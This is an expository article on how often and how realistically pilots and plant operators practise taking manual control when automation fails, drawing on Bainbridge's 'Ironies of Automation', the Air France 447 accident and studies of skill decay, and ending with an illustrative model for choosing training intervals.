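# Recurrent simulator training for emergency takeover: how often and how realistically operators must practise manual control

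## Why people who supervise automation must practise taking over

Recurrent simulator training is practice that qualified operators of a complex machine repeat in a simulator, at set intervals, for as long as they hold the job. Airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators both do it. Much of the training rehearses emergency takeovers, in which a person has to assume direct control because the automation that normally runs the machine has stopped or gone wrong.

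On a modern airliner, automation does most of the routine work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes an autopilot that moves the controls, an autothrottle that sets engine power, and a flight director that works out which control inputs the flight needs. A flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from one waypoint to the next, and an alerting system detects failures and recommends remedies. The pilots enter the route and supervise. When they take over, they must therefore navigate, diagnose problems and plan as well as move the controls. They seldom have to do this, and it often happens at a bad moment because they must also deal with whatever the autopilot could not handle.

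### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this division of labour is awkward. She was thinking mainly of process industries, where operators run a plant from a control room. She argued that designers may see the operator as unreliable and so automate whatever they can, yet leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

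An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. The difference is largely in knowing how much to do and when, which Bainbridge singled out as the part of manual skill that suffers most from disuse. An experienced operator who has lately only watched the automation may therefore control the process like a beginner. If it responds oddly after he takes over, he cannot tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own action, and correcting his mistakes adds to his workload. Something is probably already wrong with the process when he takes over, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

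Supervising automation weakens an operator's thinking in two ways. First, it gives them little chance to use and build their knowledge of the plant. People recall knowledge easily if they use it often, and they build a working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom theory is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Second, supervisors lack the running picture that someone in active control has of what the process is doing and is about to do. This picture takes time to form, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. Practice can keep general knowledge fresh, but it cannot supply this picture in advance, because the picture depends on the state of the plant at the time.

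Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that was impossible, the employer had to provide simulator practice. A very primitive simulator would be enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but accurate fast reactions needed a high-fidelity one. She also noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies more than fixed responses. Her last irony is that the most reliable automation, which almost never needs a person to step in, may require the greatest spending on operator training.

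Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, though it cites studies in places. She asserted that manual skills deteriorate when unused, but did not measure this. Later measurements complicate her claim. For instance, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots' manual skills were mostly intact, while their thinking skills had declined more.

### How much notice the person gets

In a planned handover, the person taking over knows in advance when it will happen. An airline pilot who decides to fly the approach by hand on a clear day can brief the other pilot and choose when to switch off the autopilot. Nothing has failed, so the pilot has no fault to diagnose, and the flying is routine. An operator who arrives half an hour early for a shift also has time to prepare.

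A requested takeover leaves less time. Some cars have an automated lane keeping system that drives the car under set conditions and issues a "transition demand" when the driver must resume. The system keeps control in the meantime and must be able to stop the car if the driver fails to respond. The driver has to look up and work out what the traffic is doing, but need not find out what has broken before steering. The driver then does ordinary driving, but starts without any warm-up. Driver assistance systems, which a separate UN regulation covers, help with the driving but never completely take it over. The driver remains responsible throughout and cannot assume that all is well because the system has made no request.

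Automation can fail without warning. It may disconnect, perhaps with an alarm that doesn't indicate the cause, or keep running while a fault grows. Bainbridge pointed out that a good automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the trend is beyond control. The operator then has to stabilise the machine before understanding what is wrong with it, possibly with degraded controls or false instrument readings.

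How much practice can help depends on how quickly the failure develops. Bainbridge thought that if operators can safely leave the process alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If the process can get out of control within a few seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, the response must be automatic. For failures between these extremes, a person can "buy time" with a response learned so thoroughly that it needs little thought, and she said such responses must be practised frequently on a high-fidelity simulator. Failures in a cruising aircraft belong to this middle group, because nobody can shut the aircraft down in the air.

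### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. It crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. Searchers raised the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later, and the French accident investigation authority (BEA) used them to reconstruct the flight. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet when the captain went to rest at around 2:02 universal time, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The copilot in the right seat was flying and had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. His colleague on the left had more than twice as many.

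At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that sense the air pressure from which the computers calculate airspeed, and the speed readings no longer agreed. The flight controls also changed mode. In "normal law" the computers keep the aircraft from stalling, whatever the pilot does with the stick. They now switched to "alternate law", without that protection. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, the angle of attack, and loses lift. The cure is to lower the nose.)

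The right-seat copilot said "I have the controls". The aircraft had rolled 8 degrees to the right, and he countered by moving the stick sideways, almost from stop to stop. He also pulled the nose up. Two brief stall warnings sounded. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said "we've lost the speeds" and began reading out the messages on the warning display in no clear order. None of the messages identified the airspeed fault. The colleague noticed the climb and told the flying pilot several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing through 37,000 feet.

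By 2:10:49 the roll was under control and the nose had come down to about 6 degrees. Two seconds later the stall warning sounded again and lasted 54 seconds. The flying pilot set maximum thrust and pulled the nose up. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and started to fall. At 2:11:37 the left-seat copilot took the controls, and the flying pilot took them back almost at once without a word.

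The captain returned at about 2:11:42, when the aircraft was descending at some 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings on which the warning depends. When the flying pilot later lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling up. In the third and fourth minutes all three men tried to make sense of the instruments, and none of them mentioned a stall. The recording ends at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The original fault had falsified the left-hand speed display for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61.

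Even in alternate law the A330 very nearly holds level flight by itself, and BEA concluded that the pilot needed to make only moderate manual inputs, mainly to keep the wings level. The crew then had to recognise the loss of airspeed readings and call for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which gives the nose angle and thrust to use, but neither copilot called for it.

Yet all three pilots had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in the A330 simulator in the fifteen months before the accident, the right-seat copilot as recently as 2 February 2009. Air France had set the exercise just after take-off, when it judged the danger greatest. The simulated aircraft stayed in normal law, no alarm went off, and the pilots knew what was coming. In the accident, one of the alert tones sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the long stall warning. The BEA thought this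 difference in symptoms might explain why the crew never connected what they saw with the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

The copilots had much less experience of stalls. After basic flying school, they had encountered stalls only in one or two simulator sessions while qualifying on another aircraft, the Airbus A320, in 1998 and 2004. Those exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, and the pilots expected the warning. The retention interval, the time between last practising a skill and needing it, was about five years for one copilot and more than ten for the other. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin between the normal angle of attack and a stall is very small. All of this met the regulations of the day, which, according to BEA, were based on the assumption that pilots' ability to recognise and respond to a stall remains sufficient over the years despite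 low exposure. BEA recommended that the European regulator make specific and regular stall recovery exercises mandatory, including at high altitude.

BEA also blamed the absence of any clear message about the airspeeds and a flight director that came back on and displayed commands to climb, so we cannot assume that missing practice brought the aircraft down. Air France crews had reported nine similar losses of airspeed readings in cruise between May 2008 and March 2009, and they all landed safely. BEA's study of such events suggests that crews in cruise never carried out the emergency manoeuvre, so these two copilots were not unusual in omitting it. Legal blame is still in dispute. The Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026 and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus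 guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. A lower court had cleared both in 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), and Newsday (2026) reported that both companies said they would appeal.

### Recency, training and checking

The same crew's records show three different ways in which the rules try to keep a pilot fit for the job.

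A recency requirement says that a person must have performed a task within a stated period, regardless of how well they performed it. The left-seat copilot had last landed an A330 on 9 March, and he flew the outward leg from Paris to Rio as the pilot in control because he needed recent experience to keep his qualification valid. American rules for private flying follow the same principle. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months if he wants to fly on instruments.

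Recurrent training is practice repeated after qualification to keep or restore a skill, and part of its purpose is to let trainees make mistakes. The right-seat copilot's simulator session of 2 February is an example.

On 3 February the same man took a base check, a type of proficiency check, which is a periodic test of set tasks against a stated standard. A check shows what someone can do on that day, on the tasks tested. All three pilots of flight 447 held valid qualifications, but the landing that kept the left-seat copilot current was not relevant to handling a stall at 38,000 feet.

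### Five premises

The aviation industry relies mostly on the simulator. *Lost Skills* (Pierobon, 2021), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, collected typical statements. The European regulator, EASA, called practising and testing set manoeuvres in a simulator one way to ensure that pilots stay competent. Transport Canada requires pilots to hand-fly an approach and landing during a simulated automation failure, and instructors grade them. FlightSafety International, which sells such training, called the training essential. The argument behind these statements depends on five premises, all of them necessary.

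1. Takeovers are too rare to keep the skill alive. Ordinary work, in other words, does not provide the practice. One head of training told Pierobon that long-haul pilots can fly around 900 hours a year, with very little of it by hand. The right-seat copilot of flight 447 had logged 368 hours in six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings.

2. The skill decays. Without use it must fade far enough, within a working life, to make a difference in an emergency. If it lasted by itself, good initial training would be enough.

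3. Refreshers restore it. A refresher is a short session meant to bring back something the person could once do. High-altitude hand flying was a different matter for the copilots of flight 447, since nobody had taught it to them in the first place.

4. Simulator practice carries over to a real, unexpected event. This involves two steps, one from the simulator to the actual machine, and one from an exercise that the trainee sees coming to a failure that nobody has announced.

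5. The prescribed interval is short enough. An emergency may come on the last day before the next session, and the skill has to last until then. The interval that counts is the one for the particular task. When the right-seat copilot took the controls that night, he was four months from his last unreliable-airspeed exercise and about five years from his last practice with a stall.

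## Skill decay: which parts of manual control fade, and how fast

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) defines skill decay as the loss of trained or acquired skills or knowledge after periods of nonuse. A pilot who handles an aircraft badly may never have learned the task, so to demonstrate decay a researcher has to know how well the same person, or someone comparable, performed earlier. Most researchers who have tested airline pilots had no such measurement and inferred decay from other comparisons.

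A skill can be rusty without being lost. An adult who gets on a bicycle after years away wobbles at first but soon rides smoothly. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) uses this example to distinguish retaining a skill from relearning it quickly. The wobble hardly matters on a bicycle, but in CPR the first compressions may decide whether the patient lives. An unannounced takeover is more like CPR because it leaves little time for relearning. The crew of flight 447 had less than a minute before the long stall warning.

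Quick relearning can also hide skill loss in studies that average several attempts. A golfer who misses the first putt by two feet and sinks the next nine still has a good average. Tatel gathered 1,352 comparisons of performance before and after a break, and in 378 of them people did better after it. Most of these 378 breaks lasted a week or less, so the retest probably served as extra practice, but 122 were longer. Tatel suspected that people were relearning during the test. If so, the published averages understate how badly people do on the first attempt, which is the one that matters in an emergency.

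### The general evidence

Arthur and colleagues combined results from 53 articles. In the typical experiment, researchers trained a group to a set standard, tested it, left it without practice for a while and tested it again. To compare different tasks, Arthur and colleagues put every loss on the same scale:

d = (average score after the break − average score right after training) ÷ standard deviation

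A d of −1 is a large loss. Someone who was average at the end of training would perform worse after the break than about 84 percent of the group did when newly trained.

Removing outliers left 178 results from 8,719 people, with an overall d of −0.95. Tatel later repeated the analysis on studies from the same period, but included only skills that involve physical movement. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets. Tatel's column covers only accuracy scores, and its first row includes breaks of less than a day.

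| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, movement skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

Skill loss does not rise steadily with time in either column. In the first, people seem to have lost more after two weeks than after two months, presumably because the rows contain different tasks. Different tasks probably also explain the big difference between the columns in the top row. Arthur and colleagues included studies in which people memorised nonsense syllables, and Tatel thought it plausible that such material fades within days while a useful physical skill does not. Past six months, both columns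 show a loss of more than one standard deviation, but these figures rest on very few results. Of all the results that Arthur and colleagues analysed, 88 percent came from laboratory studies.

The largest synthesis so far is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal version of Tatel's work with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It uses "procedural" in the psychological sense of knowing how to do something, not the cockpit sense of a list of steps, and covers only skills with a motor component. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for every month without use, and speed by 0.06. People had lost half of what they gained from training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed, and 11 months by a mixture of the two.

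The 6.5-month figure is a poor basis for a pilot training interval because the average includes golf putting, the insertion of breathing tubes and laboratory games. In Tatel's dissertation, the length of the break accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation between accuracy results. Accuracy also faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and people who had an occasional chance to perform during the break lost less. Both advantages apply to airline pilots. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis closer to working life, pooled 111 results and found a smaller average loss, −0.38, with no clear linear relation to the length of the break.

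Skill decay also depends on the kind of task. Arthur and colleagues found that skills faded more on cognitive tasks (average d = −1.15) than on physical ones (average d = −0.75). They defined cognitive tasks as those involving perception, mental operations, problem solving and decision making. They averaged over breaks of all lengths, so the difference may partly reflect how long people waited before the retest, but it fits findings from aircraft simulators.

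### How much the first training protects

Overlearning means practising beyond the point where the trainee first reaches the required standard. A trainee who needs ten attempts to do a task without error and then does another five has done 50 percent overlearning. Repetition may make the response more automatic, so it takes less concentration. Arthur and colleagues noted that earlier reviewers had called overlearning the most important single influence on retention. They could hardly test this claim with their own data, because 83 percent of the results came with no information about overlearning and the rest covered a narrow range.

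Overlearning may only delay skill loss. A review by the American research organisation MITRE (2021) describes an experiment in which people practised a tracking task, keeping a moving marker on target, for either one hour or eight. The eight-hour group did better at first, but after two years without practice the two groups performed equally well. The review also describes an experiment in which Fleishman and Parker retested people on a complex tracking task at intervals of up to 24 months and found that they retained the skill very well.

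An airline captain with 15,000 hours has overlearned basic aircraft control more than any laboratory can match, so we should expect this part of the skill to last better in pilots than the averages suggest. But the same captain may have practised navigating without a computer only early in their career, and handling a particular failure only a few times in a simulator.

### Four months without instrument flying

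In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published the classic experiment on forgetting how to fly by instruments. They trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, giving one group twice as much practice as the other, and tested both again after four months without practice. The trainees held the assigned flight path measurably less well in some respects, but never by enough to matter in operation. They had forgotten much more of the procedures, which are sequences of separate steps.

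Casner and colleagues advise that pilots learn the hand-eye skills well and then practise them occasionally. They recommend more frequent practice for the thinking skills, such as recalling steps, picturing where the aircraft is and recognising that something is abnormal, however well the pilot first learned them.

One explanation is that a continuous task gives repeated practice within a single session. Someone holding an altitude makes a small correction, sees the result and corrects again, perhaps hundreds of times. A checklist item comes up once, and a pilot who forgets it may get no sign of the omission. EASA's *Skills and Knowledge Degradation due to Lack of Recent Practice* (2021) adds that procedures with more steps are more vulnerable to decay.

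The wider literature does not clearly support this split. Arthur and colleagues expected skill at continuous tasks to last better than skill at fixed sequences, but found the reverse, with a d of −1.04 for continuous tasks and −0.71 for sequences. However, they classed both problem solving and tracking as continuous tasks, which Mengelkoch and colleagues had separated, so their result does little to undermine the 1971 experiment. A more serious limitation of that experiment is that its trainees stopped flying altogether after a short course, whereas airline pilots have long experience and keep flying, although automation does most of the flying.

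### Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots

Casner and colleagues tested 16 such pilots, all volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. They averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. Each spent about five hours in a highest-grade full flight simulator, flying into Memphis, where most of them had never been. A copilot working for the researchers carried out whatever the pilot delegated, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

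The first part of the experiment tested how well pilots controlled the aircraft along a route already stored in the flight management computer. They flew with full automation, then by hand with the flight director, and then on raw data, without the flight director. All 16 had trained thoroughly in raw-data flying at the start of their careers, but only two still practised it at least sometimes. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale.

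On the arrival, the pilots hardly ever left their course. They missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds with full automation. When flying by hand, they missed 11 with the flight director and 7 on raw data. They missed one altitude out of 48 with automation and five in each of the hand-flown conditions. On the final approach, they strayed from the radio beams that lead to the runway in only three of the hand-flown runs, and each time the pilot promptly abandoned the landing. When flying by hand, they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds during the missed approach, the busiest phase, in which the aircraft breaks off the landing and climbs away.

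Casner and colleagues concluded that these skills were "reasonably well-retained" but rusty enough to warrant more practice. During arrival and approach, they found no significant link between errors and either the level of automation or a pilot's recent practice. This is weak evidence of no effect, because a sample of 16 pilots would reveal only a large difference. Hansman, who commented on the research for Inside Science, considered the sample reasonable given the cost of high-fidelity simulator studies.

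For the second part, the researchers took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by VOR, a system of ground radio beacons. The pilot tunes a beacon, sets a course towards it, notices when the aircraft arrives and sets up the equipment for the next leg. The pilots had all learned this in early training but no longer practised it.

Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the first beacon correctly, and 15 reached it. Most of the errors came later. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it, and the average altitude error was 4,686 feet. Four did not set the course for the final approach. Seven were wrong by at least two nautical miles about where to break off the landing. Three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading on the missed approach. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

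The pilots evidently remembered how to work the equipment, but many failed to check the chart, establish where they were and decide what had to happen next. The computer and its moving map normally do these tasks for them. Casner and colleagues reasonably inferred that disuse was the cause, but nobody had measured how well the same pilots navigated by VOR when they were younger, and an unfamiliar airport and an unhelpful copilot must have made the task harder.

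In the third part, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, yet 12 followed the false reading until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. When the heading indicator was wrong, six followed it off course. Correct instruments were available both times, but about a third of the pilots did not visibly check them.

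The last fault made every airspeed display wrong in the same way. On flight 447 the speed readings disagreed, which at least shows that one must be false. All but one pilot followed the false speed until the stick shaker went off, vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the others had between 4 and 13.

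Skill loss may be only part of the explanation. Thirteen pilots recalled considerable early training with puzzling instrument readings, but the seven who said they still practised this at least sometimes in recurrent training did no better than the rest. Casner told Inside Science, "We're not really teaching how to plan for investigating and troubleshooting." Pilots who have rehearsed only a few familiar failures may never have learned a general method for investigating an unfamiliar one, and repeating the same exercises more often will not teach them one.

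The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with full automation, compared with 7 percent on raw data. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots' own skills fade if they stop following the flight when the computer is navigating. The correlations could equally arise because some pilots are less attentive than others whatever the equipment. If the researchers are right, pilots could preserve these skills on ordinary flights by keeping their minds on what the automation is doing.

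### Long-haul and short-haul pilots

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016), a German study, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about manual flying skills. It tested 126 pilots from one European airline. The airline selected them at random, which matters because confident pilots may be the first to volunteer for such a test. In a simulator, the pilots flew a raw-data approach to Munich in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet above the ground. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown.

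*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a further analysis of the same data, describes the four groups of pilots. Short-haul first officers were 30 years old on average and had made 16 landings in the past 30 days. Short-haul captains were 43 and had made 17. Long-haul first officers were 36 and had made two or three, and long-haul captains were 50 and had made three or four.

Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots, and a pilot's fleet predicted performance better than anything else. Haslbeck and Hörmann concluded that recent practice mattered more than total flying hours or years since flight school. Comparing the four groups helps to rule out age as the main cause, because short-haul captains were older than long-haul first officers and had left flight school about six years earlier, but belonged to the more accurate fleet.

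Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) probably studied some of the same pilots in an earlier paper, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. They compared the two extremes, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers, and measured distance from the landing beams in "dots", the marks on the pilot's display. Licensing standards allow one dot at most. The captains' largest deviation to the right of the runway line averaged 0.65 dots, against 0.30 for the first officers. Their largest deviation above the glide path averaged 0.80 dots, against 0.48. The captains' root mean square error, which reflects accuracy over the whole approach, was more than twice as large both horizontally and vertically. Seven of the 27 captains and two of the 30 first officers exceeded the licensing limits at some point.

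Besides how often they land, these groups differed in the aircraft they flew and in their recent simulator training. The captains flew a simulated Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. The researchers argued that Airbus designs the two to handle alike and that a heavy aircraft may be steadier in gusts. The study of 126 pilots has the same problem, because every long-haul pilot flew the larger type. All the pilots attended four simulator sessions a year, but the captains' last two had focused more on decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised flying by hand. Some of the first officers' advantage may therefore come from recent simulator practice rather than their daily work.

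Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had already found a similar effect of recent practice. Pilots flew a demanding exercise by hand, and an examiner rated a significant proportion of them poor. Their results depended on how much they had hand-flown recently, not over their whole careers. Airspeed control was among the skills that suffered. The thesis opens with an accident of this kind, in which the crew of an Airbus A321 chose to hand-fly an approach to East Midlands airport in good weather. They switched off the flight director after it failed to prompt the descent, and the pilot then let the speed drop too far and struck the runway with the tail.

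In work published in 2010, Ebbatson and three colleagues also analysed how the pilots moved the controls. A large airliner responds slowly and smooths out clumsy inputs, so the control movements revealed effects of recent practice that the aircraft's path alone did not.

### Grades on an unbriefed test

In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots in the United States flew five manoeuvres during recurrent training without a briefing, a method known as "first look". The manoeuvres were a take-off, an engine failure during take-off, a holding pattern, a landing approach and a missed approach. The pilots had no flight director, automatic thrust or map. A check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 meant meeting the standard for an American airline pilot's licence.

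All five averages were below 4. Take-offs had the best average, at 3.2, and the holding pattern, in which the pilot flies repeated circuits around a fixed point, had the worst, at under 2.4. A grade of 2 meant major deviations lasting more than ten seconds. Yet every pilot had agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data.

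Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of large and small airliners, although in a typical 20-hour assignment a large-airliner pilot might make two landings and a small-airliner pilot 12 to 15. This counts against the German result. Groups of 12 and 18 pilots, graded on a five-point scale, may have been too small to reveal the difference. Short-haul landings may also maintain a skill only if the pilot uses that skill during them. A pilot who makes 15 landings with the flight director on practises following its commands but gets no practice in raw-data flying.

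Gillen's grades reflect mental skill as well as hand skill. The holding pattern received the lowest grade, and flying one without a map or a flight management computer is largely a problem in mental geometry. Gillen also had no grades from earlier in the pilots' careers, so we know that these pilots fell short of the licence standard when tested, but not how far they had declined.

### Do hand skills last or erode?

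Much of the conflict between the conclusions "hand skills last" and "automation erodes fine motor skills" comes from how the researchers measured error. In the American experiment, Casner and colleagues counted an error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, so a pilot could drift some way off course without scoring one. Haslbeck and his colleagues recorded every deviation, however small. Casner and colleagues might well have found the same imprecision if they had done so too. Conversely, 20 of the 27 long-haul captains in Germany stayed within the licensing limits in bad weather, a result one could fairly call "mostly intact".

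The two studies also used different comparison groups. Casner and colleagues compared the same 747 pilots under different levels of automation, and then compared their hand flying with their navigation. They tested no short-haul pilots, so their experiment could not show whether the 747 pilots were less precise than short-haul pilots. Haslbeck and Hörmann tested only the flying of an approach, so their results cannot show whether navigation or diagnosis fades faster.

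Pilots who seldom fly by hand probably lose precision first, and most of them can probably still keep the aircraft within safe limits. But seven of the 27 captains, about a quarter, were exceptions. That is too many to ignore, and these were working pilots with valid licences.

Lost precision may also do harm indirectly. EASA points out that people who have lost proficiency need more effort for the same task, which leaves them less spare mental capacity. A rusty pilot might need all their attention to hold the altitude and so fail to work out why the airspeed is wrong. Casner and colleagues could not fully test this because they did not vary how well their pilots could fly by hand. If the effect is real, practising hand-flying would also help pilots think through problems while flying.

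### Knowledge and thinking after months away

Not all mental skills fade alike. *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a report on a US transport department study completed in 2024, examined the knowledge and mental skills that airline pilots use to manage the flight path. The researchers compared three groups of eight current or former pilots of the Boeing 737 or Airbus A320. One group met the American requirement for recent experience. The others had last flown 6 to 12 months and 12 to 24 months earlier. Each pilot completed seven scenarios in a simulator.

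The knowledge most vulnerable to loss was factual knowledge of the automation: what the flight management system, autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust do, how they interact, and what the displayed modes mean. This is a problem for anyone taking over, who often must first establish what the automation was doing and which parts of it still work. The mental skills of collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed to suffer more than those of predicting, planning and communicating. Pilots who had been away for more than a year did the first three slightly less often.

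These findings are tentative. Each group had only eight pilots, split between two aircraft types, and the researchers compared different people instead of following the same ones over time. They also concluded that time away was not the only cause of the differences. Their results do not fully agree with the American 747 experiment, in which many pilots failed to work out what had to happen next, surely a failure of planning. But those pilots were using equipment they had not touched for years, whereas the pilots in the 2024 study returned to a type of aircraft they knew.

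The pandemic could have provided a far larger test, because airlines grounded thousands of pilots for months, but most of what we know about the effects comes from pilots' own reports. *The Role of Self-Study in Addressing Competency Decline Among Airline Pilots* (2024) surveyed 234 pilots who had been off work. They had expected their hand flying to suffer most, but reported that it returned quickly when they went back. They took significantly longer to regain their knowledge of procedures and regulations, their general knowledge, their situational awareness and their ability to manage workload.

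The pattern matches the one from 1971 and suggests rustiness in hand flying more than lasting loss. But it depends on the pilots' own judgement, and Gillen's pilots were poor judges of their own flying. Pilots may also be less likely to notice a missed step in a procedure than a clumsy landing. The questionnaire also didn't show what would have happened if the automation had failed on the first day back, before the pilots' hand skills had returned.

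Incident counts from those years cannot fill the gap unless they are adjusted for the number of flights, because traffic had collapsed. During the crisis, EASA told airlines to treat procedures as "highly sensitive to proficiency decay". It admitted that research on the decay of complex skills in aviation was limited, and that it had taken some of its advice from medicine and the armed forces.

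## Frequency: how to choose the interval between practice sessions

An interval between practice sessions is short enough if operators can still do the task safely on its last day. To find the longest safe interval, a training manager needs to know how well operators perform at the end of a session, how fast they lose the skill afterwards, and the lowest level of performance that is still safe.

An instructor can measure the starting skill level in the simulator, although a score from the end of a session overstates the skill of people who have just repeated the same task several times. Measuring how fast skill fades requires a retest after a break. The minimum acceptable level is the hardest to settle because it is partly a judgement about acceptable risk. For hand-flying an approach, the licensing limit of one dot from the landing beam could serve as the minimum. A time limit for recognising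 a false airspeed reading is harder to set because it depends on the aircraft's height and on what the other pilot is doing.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an instructor scores a task from 0 to 1, and that the score fades exponentially, which means that it loses the same fraction of its value every month:

P(t) = P0 exp(−t/k)

P0 is the score at the end of a session, t is the number of months since then, and k is a constant that is larger for skills that last longer. With a k of 24 months, the score drops by about 4 percent of its current value each month. With a k of 60 months, it drops by less than 2 percent. The skill reaches its limit when P(t) equals the floor, and solving for t gives

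longest safe interval = k ln(P0 ÷ floor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If people finish a session at 0.95 and the floor is 0.80, the logarithm comes to about 0.172. For an emergency procedure with a k of 24 months, the longest safe interval is then about 4 months. For hand flying with a k of 60 months, it is about 10.

One interval cannot suit both skills. If the airline schedules both every ten months, its pilots will spend about the last six months below the floor on the procedure and drop to 0.63 by the end. If it schedules both every four months, they won't fall below the floor on either skill, but they will practise hand flying more than twice as often as they need to.

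The choice of floor can affect the interval as much as the rate of decay does. Raising the floor from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts the two intervals to 1.3 and 3.2 months. Two regulators who agree on all the experimental results could still prescribe intervals that differ by a factor of three if they choose different floors.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes an average person. If a group's average k is 24 months, someone whose k is 12 months will reach the floor after two months instead of four. If the airline bases its interval on the average, perhaps half of its pilots will be below the floor on the last day of the interval.

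It also leaves out how quickly pilots relearn. Two pilots may both score 0.75 on their first attempt after a break, but one may return to 0.95 after two more tries while the other needs an hour. This difference affects how long the refresher should last.

People often forget more slowly after each round of practice, so a refresher may lengthen the safe interval as well as restore the score. If each refresher raised k by half, from 24 months to 36 and then 54, the safe interval would grow from about four months to six and then nine. A newly qualified pilot would therefore need more frequent sessions than a veteran, but a fixed calendar gives both the same interval.

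Finally, forgetting may not be exponential. Many memory researchers describe it with a power law, in which people lose a lot at first and then less and less. A simple version is P(t) = P0(1 + t)^−b, with t in months and a larger b for faster forgetting. Using a power law can shorten or lengthen the safe interval, depending on when operators were retested. If the only retest took place after a year and the score was 0.58, an exponential curve through that point reaches the floor of 0.80 after four months, but a power-law curve reaches it after six weeks because most of the loss comes early. If the only retest took place after one month and the score was 0.91, the exponential curve again reaches the floor at about four months, but the power-law curve takes about fifteen. A single retest is therefore a poor basis for choosing an interval unless the retest delay is close to that interval.

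Some skills may also level off instead of fading towards zero. If a skill levels off above the floor, no interval is too long for it, at least by this measure.

### Spacing and overlearning

People usually retain more from several sessions with gaps between them than from the same amount of practice in one block, which psychologists call the spacing effect. One explanation is that people seldom lose a skill entirely, but other memories interfere with recalling it. Recalling the steps after a gap takes effort, and this effort makes them easier to recall the next time, whereas repeating the task after five minutes requires almost no recall.

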